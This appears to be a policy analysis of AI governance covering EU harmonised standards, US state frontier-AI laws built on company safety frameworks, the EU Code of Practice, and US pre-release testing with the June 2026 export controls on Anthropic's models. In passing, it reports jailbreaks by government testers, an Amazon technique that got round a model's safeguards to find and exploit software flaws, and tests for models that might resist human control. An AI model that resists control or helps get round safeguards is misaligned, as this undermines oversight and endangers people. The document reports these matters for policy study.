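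Colorado shows the risk to a standard's sponsors of relying on a single statute. The standards' legal force depended on a duty that businesses disliked, and businesses were organised well enough to get it removed. Welfare claimants in India had no comparable way to change section 7 of the Aadhaar Act. According to Nixon Peabody's *Colorado legislature passes bill to repeal and replace the Colorado AI Act* (2026), the frameworks still matter for complying with laws elsewhere, so a company that operates in several states may keep using them.

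### European harmonised standards

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring, education and critical infrastructure. Some are vague. For instance, a system's remaining risks must be "acceptable", but the Act does not say how much risk that allows. Legislators left such details to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the request of the European Commission.

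CEN and CENELEC gave the task to JTC 21, a joint committee they set up in 2021. After the committee drafts a standard, the public can comment through national standards bodies, which normally vote on the final text. The European Commission then checks whether the standard reflects the law, according to its *General FAQ*. If satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the cited standard has a "presumption of conformity", meaning that the authorities treat it as complying with the requirements the standard covers.

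Harmonised standards are voluntary. A company can prove compliance another way, but it must then work out what the Act requires and defend its interpretation to regulators, so most companies will probably prefer the standard. For many high-risk systems, a company can follow the standard, assess its own system and put it on the market without outside inspection.

In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), an Irish dispute over defective stone beneath a youth centre, the EU's highest court held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law even though a private body wrote it. In 2024 it ruled that the public interest required access to harmonised standards on toy safety, which the standards bodies had been selling.

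The AI standards are late. In a Substack post, the standards specialist Adam Leon Smith blamed their complexity, the limited resources of the standards bodies, the need for consensus on a very large committee, and requirements in the Act that no existing international standard covered. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that, to save time, they would skip the formal vote if the public comment stage went well, and deal with the comments in the next version. They called the measure exceptional and temporary. Skipping the vote removes the national bodies' last chance to reject a text, and faults that commenters find can remain in the first version.

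In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's high-risk duties, partly because the voluntary standards were not ready. CEN and CENELEC adopted a quality management standard in July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) lists it as in force from 14 October. A standard creates a presumption of conformity only once the Commission has cited it.

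Adopting an existing international standard would have been quicker, but the European Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 could not satisfy the Act's rules on quality management. It found that the standard and the Act used different concepts of risk and had different aims. ISO management standards mainly help an organisation meet its own objectives, while the Act is meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Colorado accepted the same standard in 2024 as a basis for a company's risk programme.

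### Who sits on the committee

*Bias baked in* (2025), by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, examined the risk of standards capture by counting the members of JTC 21. The organisation searched LinkedIn and other public sources and found 143 people who said they took part. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. Microsoft and IBM had four current employees each, although more than half of the corporate representatives worked for European firms.

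The count covers less than half the committee, which had more than 300 experts according to the ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Assuming a total of 300, the business share would be 26% (78 out of 300) if none of the uncounted members worked for companies or consultancies, and 78% if all of them did. The true share is probably well inside that range, but people who advertise their committee work on LinkedIn may not be typical of the rest.

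The Commission's statements do not settle whether industry has a majority. In January 2025 it told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry "still represents the majority of participants". In its 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, it cited a March 2025 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The survey results are on a platform closed to the public. The survey may also have counted some consultants as independents, although companies may be paying them.

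Influence matters more than numbers, and companies can gain it in several ways. A firm with offices in several countries can join several national delegations. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries who seemed independent and supported the same view, but turned out to "have the same line manager". Kris Shrishak, who took part in the work on behalf of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, said that drafting often starts from a blank page and a call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can offer it as a draft, and the closer the standard stays to that policy, the less the company has to change.

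Companies may also prefer standards that prescribe a process instead of a result. The committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, said that many participants favoured best practice over enforceable requirements and that process standards could be harder to enforce. Under such a standard, a company could follow every step for detecting bias and still sell a system that discriminates.

### The case for letting industry write standards

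The main defence of letting companies help write the standards is that they know how the technology works. The Commission says the job requires highly technical people with industry experience, and that the companies that will use the standards have a reasonable claim to help write them. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted committee members to be free of conflicts of interest, as members of the Commission's own expert groups must be. The Commission replied that such a rule would exclude everyone who works for an AI provider. That objection is serious, but it does not apply to Corporate Europe Observatory's other request, that members disclose their employers and clients.

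Several checks also limit what companies can do. Anyone can comment on a draft, the Commission reviews the final text, and national governments or the European Parliament can object to an approved standard. About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together. The rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 is better evidence that the checks work, because large international firms generally want European standards to stay close to international ones.

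Groups outside big business also hold some important positions. Small Business Standards, an association for smaller firms, leads the working group on risk management and quality management, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness. The EU gives four organisations representing small firms, consumers, workers and environmental interests a total of about €4.2 million a year for work on all kinds of standards. The Commission admits that they still struggle with the cost of taking part and the length of the process.

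Expertise in machine learning is a weaker qualification for deciding how much discrimination is acceptable than for settling technical questions. *Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023) argues that standards bodies seem to lack both the knowledge and the legitimacy to interpret human rights. The legal scholars Yeung and Shaw propose that the Commission itself take charge of politically contested digital standards by issuing "common specifications", according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. The AI Act already allows this. The Commission has said it would reconsider the option if the committee's standards prove inadequate, but it would need to find the technical expertise, and companies would still lobby it.

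Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman about the committee's secrecy. Committee members may not reveal who else takes part, and the Commission says even its own officials can see only which national body appointed each expert. On 25 November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission reviews the standards meaningfully before approving them, but asked it to improve transparency, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Outsiders cannot check whether business dominates the committee until the standards bodies publish members' employers and clients.

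## AI companies' safety commitments and the laws that copy them

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to do much of what they had already promised voluntarily. The laws centre on the safety framework, a document in which a company publishes which severe risks it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. They apply to frontier models, those at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. The first promises date from July 2023 and the first of these laws from September 2025.

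### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to look for dangerous abilities in their models by "red-teaming", in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They also promised to share information about risks, to reward outsiders who report flaws, and to protect their model weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy of a model. The other four commitments covered labelling AI-made images and sound, publicly reporting each model's abilities and limits, researching harms to society, and using AI on problems such as climate change.

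The commitments carried no penalties, and the White House set up no way to check whether the companies kept them. But the companies said they would follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force, so the commitments were written with binding rules in mind.

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Later in May, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and the total later reached 20. Each signatory agreed to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define for itself the level at which a risk would become intolerable. Each also pledged not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

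### How well companies kept the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the eight commitments, such as whether a company pays outsiders for finding flaws in its AI systems. They searched what each company had published by the end of 2024 for evidence. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

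The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced models, averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7%.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, and 11 of them scored zero. The paper gives the average score as 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results, but only the 17% figure can be right. Five companies scored above zero, and none met more than two of the three indicators, so the average could not exceed 10 out of 48, or 20.8%.

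The highest average score, 92.2%, was for labelling AI-made images and sound, but half the companies made no such models and got the points automatically. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

These scores measure what companies published, and a company could protect its weights well without describing how. Most of the commitments did not oblige companies to publish anything. The study has no scores from before July 2023, so it cannot show whether the commitments changed what companies did. Companies that scored well may already have been doing most of what they committed to.

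### How companies revised their frameworks

Companies have since both strengthened and weakened their frameworks. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added tests for models that could manipulate people on a large scale and for models that might resist human control. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks. It also reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones, though it said it would announce any such change.

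Anthropic made the most significant change. Its 2023 framework had promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause even if competitors did not, arguing that a pause by one company would not make the world safer if less careful developers carried on. The new version added regular public reports on risk.

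Anthropic's argument is reasonable for a company acting alone, but it shows the limits of voluntary commitments. When rivals have not made the same promises, a company has most reason to drop the most burdensome ones. A law binding every leading developer would remove that reason, at least among the companies it covered.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California first tried to pass a much stricter law. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and placed duties on outside auditors and companies that rent out computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September after strong opposition from industry. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and might give the public a false sense of security.

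A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also written by Senator Scott Wiener. It took effect on 1 January 2026. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four main duties: publish a safety framework, post a report before releasing a new frontier model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's emergency office, and report serious safety incidents. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

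SB 53 did not fix the problem Newsom had raised. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, the same figure as in SB 1047. The duty to publish a framework applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. An early draft let the attorney general propose covering smaller developers, but legislators removed that provision. Newsom and the industry seem to have found SB 53 acceptable because it required less than SB 1047.

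### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after securing an agreement to bring it closer to the California law. The final version omits the original's requirement for outside audits and its ban on developers releasing models that posed too high a risk.

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois' SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as sharing one template, with closely matching definitions and thresholds. Illinois brought back the outside audit, requiring developers with more than $500 million in revenue to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the law. The audits begin in 2028, a year after most of the law takes effect.

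Illinois lawmakers estimated that the three states account for about 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026). A developer could not easily avoid all three and has little reason to write a separate framework for each. For this reason, Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concludes that the three states have in effect created a national framework.

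### The nine frameworks that CSIS compared

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares nine texts. Six are state bills or laws, including SB 1047. The others are the Seoul commitments, the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, and a proposal that Anthropic wrote for legislators. All nine contain the same four duties: to write a safety framework, assess a model's risks, reduce those risks, and publish the framework, with commercial secrets removed if necessary.

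The agreement among the nine texts is weaker evidence for these duties than it looks, because the texts were not written independently. The same few companies commented on most of them, and some of the same experts worked on several. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU Code. Rishi Bommasani, a co-author of the study of the White House commitments, helped lead another of the Code's working groups. He also co-wrote a report on frontier AI that Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047.

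The table shows what happened to the more demanding duties.

| Text | Ability to shut a model down | Ban on releasing a model that is too risky | Compulsory outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SB 53, California | No | No | Added in July 2025, then removed |
| RAISE Act, New York | No | Removed before signing | Removed before signing |
| SB 315, Illinois | No | No | Annual audit from 2028 |
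| EU Code of Practice | No | Yes, for signatories | Yes, with exceptions |

CSIS found that the stricter bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. After California settled on the lighter version, New York's law and a pending Massachusetts bill quickly moved towards it, which CSIS suggests may be a form of lock-in. This differs from lock-in with Aadhaar, where departments had built the number into their payments, because no large organisation depended on SB 53 when New York copied it. Legislators probably copied it because it had already passed a governor's review, and because companies would find it hard to object in New York to rules they had accepted in California.

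The state laws also cover fewer dangers than the European rules. They define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The EU Code also covers risks such as large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

It is unclear how many companies the state laws cover. Using public estimates from May 2026, CSIS counted only three models above 10²⁶ operations, made by OpenAI and xAI, but the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic among the companies that Illinois covers. Developers rarely publish operation counts, so CSIS probably missed some models.

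### The European Code of Practice

The EU passed its law first and then produced a voluntary code. The AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties normally apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, but the Commission can also designate smaller models. Because the duties are broad, the Commission had independent experts draft a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, that explains how to meet them.

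Signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but the duties in the AI Act apply to companies whether or not they sign. A signatory can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code, while other companies must prove it in some other way. The Code therefore works much like a harmonised standard. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. Meta refused, saying that the Code went further than the Act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

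The most disputed requirement in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is outside evaluation. A signatory must have independent experts test its model unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find suitable experts. Industry representatives said this went beyond what the AI Act requires. Yoshua Bengio replied that companies should not "grade their own homework". If few qualified evaluators exist, the second exception could excuse most companies from the rule, although yearly demand for evaluators would also give more people a reason to enter the field.

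The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August 2026. It promised to be lenient during that first year with signatories that were trying in good faith to follow the Code. It can now demand documents, test models itself, and order companies to restrict or withdraw them. The Code has had little testing so far, because by December 2026 the Commission had held these powers for only four months, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

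### What changes when a pledge becomes a duty

In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model and published a safety report only some weeks later. Critics accused Google of breaking its public commitments, but it faced no penalty. Under SB 53 a developer must post its report by the time it makes a new frontier model available to others, and the state could sue a developer that misses that deadline.

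The state penalties are small for companies of this size. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation. Illinois and New York can impose up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.005% of that revenue. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum for the same company would be $600 million. An American developer might still fear the publicity of a lawsuit more than the fine.

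Only the state attorney general can sue under the main provisions in California and Illinois. Members of the public who think a company has ignored its framework can only complain. Enforcement therefore depends on one elected official in each state, who needs staff able to tell whether a company tested a model properly. Employees may be the best source of evidence, so whistleblower protections matter, but legislators removed them from the RAISE Act.

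The state laws are unusual because each company writes most of the rules it must follow. Developers must implement and comply with their frameworks, not only publish them (DLA Piper, 2026). A company that promised to test for biological weapons risks and didn't could now be fined. No state official has to approve the framework, and the laws set no minimum level of safety for it.

A company can still weaken its framework under SB 53, but it must publish any materially changed version, with its reasons, within 30 days. It must also update the framework at least once a year. Anthropic's removal of its pledge to pause would probably have been lawful with a published explanation. But the law prevents a company from quietly ignoring its framework while leaving the old text on its website.

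This arrangement could lead companies to promise less. Suppose one company commits in its framework to complete a specific set of tests before every release, and another commits to such testing as it considers appropriate. An attorney general could easily prove a breach of the first commitment but would struggle to prove a breach of the second. When frameworks were voluntary, a precise promise improved a company's reputation at little legal risk, but now it also creates liability. Competitors, journalists and large customers can compare the published frameworks, which may discourage vagueness, but the legal incentive favors it.

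The Illinois audit only partly addresses this problem. An auditor can find that a company has not followed its framework, and perhaps that the framework is too vague to check, but cannot require the company to adopt a stricter one. CSIS adds that the Illinois law can penalise auditors as well as developers, which might discourage independent researchers from doing audits.

### Whether the commitments made the laws possible or limited them

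On the favourable reading, the voluntary phase worked as a trial. Companies showed they could write frameworks, test for severe risks and publish the results without giving up trade secrets or falling behind. Legislators could then require these practices with less fear of demanding the impossible. The laws also bind companies that did little voluntarily, and stop a signatory from abandoning the practices altogether when a competitor overtakes it or its chief executive changes.

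Newsom and Pritzker have both presented their laws as models for others. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states. Illinois then passed a law that went beyond California's. On this reading, the laws set a legal minimum that later legislatures can raise as auditors, regulators and companies gain experience.

On a critical reading, companies' existing practice limited what the law could require. Leading developers were already mostly carrying out the duties common to the state laws. The duties that would have changed their behaviour most, such as a ban on releasing a dangerous model, were dropped along the way. Anthropic's proposal omitted security measures, which every other text in the CSIS comparison contains. CSIS calls the shared duties a lowest common denominator and cites several assessments that rated company practice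 poorly. In one, by the research group SaferAI, the best company scored 34% for risk management. Making an inadequate practice compulsory may also reassure the public and reduce the demand for a better one.

In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model and withheld it from general release because it could find large numbers of software vulnerabilities. This was consistent with the pledge the company had made in Seoul. CSIS points out that no authority could have compelled that decision, and another company might have released the model. Two months later, the federal government did restrict foreigners' access to Mythos, but it had to use export controls, which Congress did not design for this purpose.

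The record supports the critical reading of what the laws contain, but it doesn't show that the voluntary commitments caused the laws' limits. California's legislature passed SB 1047 a year after the White House commitments, when several companies had already published frameworks, so existing industry practice did not stop legislators from asking for more. The bill failed because companies persuaded the governor to veto it, which they might have done even if they had never made a pledge.

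It is also hard to show that the pledges forestalled legislation. They plainly failed to do so in the three states. They may have succeeded in Congress, which has passed no law on frontier models since 2023, but Congress has also failed to pass a general privacy law, where there was no comparable set of pledges. OpenAI publicly called for the government to license powerful models in 2023, so at least one signatory was not then trying to avoid regulation altogether.

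If the laws are a floor, states should keep adding duties, as Illinois did with audits, whereas if they are a ceiling, bills should keep losing their stricter provisions before passage. Michigan's bill, which would require audits and is still at an early stage, is a useful test. So far one state out of three has gone beyond the template. A federal law could stop other states from doing the same.

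### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress can override state laws, a power called preemption. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That December President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" ones. The order cannot itself repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court to strike the law down or Congress to override it. EPIC, a privacy group, has since contested each of these federal moves, arguing that neither a president nor an agency can erase a state law (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

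In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models but not those on how people use AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a document from Trahan's office described the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as "federalized", with state attorneys general still able to enforce the standards. The draft did not distinguish federalizing these laws from preempting them.

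Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would require the largest developers to publish frameworks, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department. According to Capitol Releases, the sponsors narrowed the bill's override of state law after seven weeks of consultation, and the advocacy group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the June draft, endorsed the new version. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill still overrode state safeguards and gave employees no way to report violations.

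Federal proposals to override state AI laws have changed a great deal since 2025. The first would have stopped states from regulating for ten years without setting any federal rules. The FRONTIER Act would require independent audits nationwide, a duty that only Illinois has enacted. In exchange, developers would get one set of rules, much as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted from a national E-Verify law. Supporters of stricter regulation would get audits sooner than by persuading each state, but they could lose the ability to improve on one state's law in another. An override that expired after a few years, like the one in the June draft, would limit that loss.

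The FRONTIER Act is still pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). On 19 November Trahan published a summary of an updated version and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. Unless both chambers pass the bill before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a Congress that Democrats will control. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the state laws to survive the change in control but thinks it could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

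## Government testing of AI models before release

Government testing of AI models has followed a less open path than companies' safety frameworks, which state legislatures turned into law through public bills. In the United States and Britain, the leading AI companies let government scientists test some of their models before release, under agreements that no law requires. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to stop foreigners from using two models made by Anthropic, which had taken part in this testing. Anthropic withdrew both models worldwide, and people have argued since about whether the testing is still voluntary.

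### What the testers do

Two bodies do most of the government testing of AI models before release. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government's technology department, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the American standards agency. Neither has the legal power to demand access to a model.

Testers try to find out how a model could help someone with harmful aims. They give it tasks an attacker would need done, such as finding an unknown flaw in widely used software, and compare the results with those of older models or human experts. They also look for "jailbreaks", prompts that get round its safeguards. Safeguards interfere with the tests of what a model can do, because a model that refuses to answer can look like one that doesn't know the answer. Developers therefore often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed,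 according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Staff from other agencies can join in, and some tests can take place on classified systems. OpenAI argues that no private company can match the government's access to intelligence or its expertise in biological and nuclear defence, which is a good reason for officials to do some of the testing themselves.

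CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. It has since renegotiated both to fit the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk reported. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

The British and American institutes have sometimes published their findings. In November 2024 they issued a joint report on a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, covering biology, hacking, software development and safeguards. The American testers bypassed the model's built-in safeguards in most attempts. The institutes tested the model before its release but published the report four weeks afterwards, and Anthropic was free to release the model whatever they found.

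### From Mythos to the executive order

President Trump rescinded his predecessor's main AI order on his first day in office. His administration became more interested in testing in April 2026 with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which, according to Tom's Hardware, found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic let selected organisations use the model so that they could repair their own systems.

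By early May the White House was negotiating with the leading companies. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the companies cooperated partly to avoid "more draconian steps". This resembles the forestalling that Maxwell and colleagues modelled.

Trump cancelled a signing ceremony for the order planned for 21 May because he disliked the text, and told reporters he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, Newsday reported. The main change after that was a shorter review period, apparently down from 90 days, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*.

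Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a company can ask the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, using a classified test of hacking ability. The company can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. The 30 days come before this first limited release, so the public may wait longer.

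CAISI had the most experience with this work but got no named role. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that officials had told CAISI to take down its May announcement while the White House worked on the order.

Two clauses in the order matter for the later dispute. One provides that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. The other preserves federal departments' existing legal powers.

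### The export controls of June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to Glasswing partners. Before the launch, the US government, the UK institute and private testers spent a total of thousands of hours helping Anthropic test Fable's safeguards.

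Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The company could no longer give any foreign national access to either model without a licence, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) wrote that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

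Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It later wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Amazon and the government both had the researchers' report and could have repeated the comparison.

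Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains the legal basis for the controls. Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also relied on a regulation that lets it notify a particular company that certain exports need a licence because they might reach a foreign military-intelligence service. Commerce had already sent such notices, which officials call "is informed" letters, to the chipmaker Nvidia about sales to China.

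Mayer Brown considered this use of the powers new in several ways. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had said in three published opinions since 2009 that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it had none. The military-intelligence regulation concerns particular countries, such as China and Russia, while the letter covered all foreigners. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing that it exceeded the department's powers.

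On 26 June Commerce exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos 5 restriction. The same day, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but released it only to a small group of organisations, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had limited the release at the government's request and did not want this to become the long-term default. TechSpot reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) that the administration would approve customers case by case.

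Commerce lifted the controls on Anthropic on 30 June, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller program that screens requests. Anthropic said the classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless coding requests. The company also promised to give government testers earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power. The administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch about a week later.

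The compulsion in June came from export law, and the voluntary scheme played no part in it. Neither of the grounds that Commerce cited depends on the executive order. The voluntary framework did not yet exist, since officials had until 1 August to write it, and Anthropic had not refused to be tested. The directive did not conflict with the order's promise not to create a licence, because that promise covers only what the order itself authorises, and another clause in the order left export powers unchanged.

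### The unpublished framework

A White House official said in August that the framework was complete and had met its deadline. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the government was inviting companies to take part but not requiring them to. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it, or when companies would begin to use it.

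In September a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the AI testing framework. Stan (2026) noted in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies had read the framework while most developers of open-source models had not. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that, as of 13 October, outsiders still did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September, but the administration then declined to hand over key documents, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

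In early December a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). No act of Congress requires developers to do so.

### Is it licensing?

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), written by Adam Conner for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes the fullest case that the framework is voluntary in name only. Conner accepts that no single step created a licensing system, but argues that the steps add up to one because the government now sets the standard, chooses who gets early access and decides when the public can have a model. He also worries that a president could name one political party as a trusted partner and leave out the other without anyone outside knowing.

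Each of the three forms of compulsion fits a different event. The directive of 12 June was a legal mandate, but it ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access, not to submit a model for testing.

The way the controls ended looks more like a conditional mandate. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that Commerce dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, including more access for government testers. If officials made the commitments a condition, Anthropic had to accept more testing to bring the model back. Some of the commitments covered work the company was already doing, so it may have given up less than this suggests.

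OpenAI's limited preview is consistent with practical compulsion. No rule required it, but two weeks earlier the government had shut down a competitor's best model within hours, and a company that ignored a request to delay would have risked the same. OpenAI called the preview the strongest path to a wide release. HSF Kramer similarly wrote of the framework as a whole that the threat of sudden export controls makes it risky not to take part. The evidence is still thin, because it rests on one company's response to one request, and no developer is known to have refused such a request.

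Anthropic received the directive even though it had let the government test its safeguards. The directive was therefore not a penalty for staying out of testing, and a company that takes part still can't count on being allowed to release its model.

The system also lacks much of the protection that licence applicants normally have. They usually know the criteria, get a decision with reasons and can appeal. AI developers outside the framework can't read the criteria, and the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. "Licensing in practice" fairly describes the government's power over releases, but it makes the system sound more orderly than it is.

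Officials can correctly say that the framework is voluntary. Its text may well contain no requirement, and the order could not have authorised one. This defence is weak because a developer has to consider everything the government can do, including under other laws. It is the same argument as a minister calling an identity card optional because one department has made no rule about it.

The June controls are harder to defend as a last resort, because by Anthropic's account officials sent the letter without first showing the company the evidence or asking for a fix. When the two sides did work together, they had a fix in under three weeks. But Fable 5 was already in wide use, the government believed its safeguards had a serious hole, and Congress had given it no law designed for the purpose. Officials who thought attackers might use the model that weekend had few quicker ways to stop them.

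### The argument that the order is too weak

Other critics have the opposite complaint, that the framework does too little. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the voluntary framework leaves gaps if major developers decline to join, if the definition of a covered model is narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. The order also concentrates on hacking, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that it should go further and require tests for biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In September a coalition letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the Senate for binding standards and compulsory independent audits, arguing that voluntary transparency goes only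 as far as companies allow.

Conner may be right that some companies are compelled in practice, and these critics may be right that others can simply stay out. The threat works on a developer that sells access to a model running on its own computers, because the developer can switch the model off and loses money every day it is off. It works much less well on one that publishes its model's weights, because a letter can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Developers in China are outside the framework and beyond the reach of the letters. The arrangement therefore puts most pressure on the American companies that were already cooperating.

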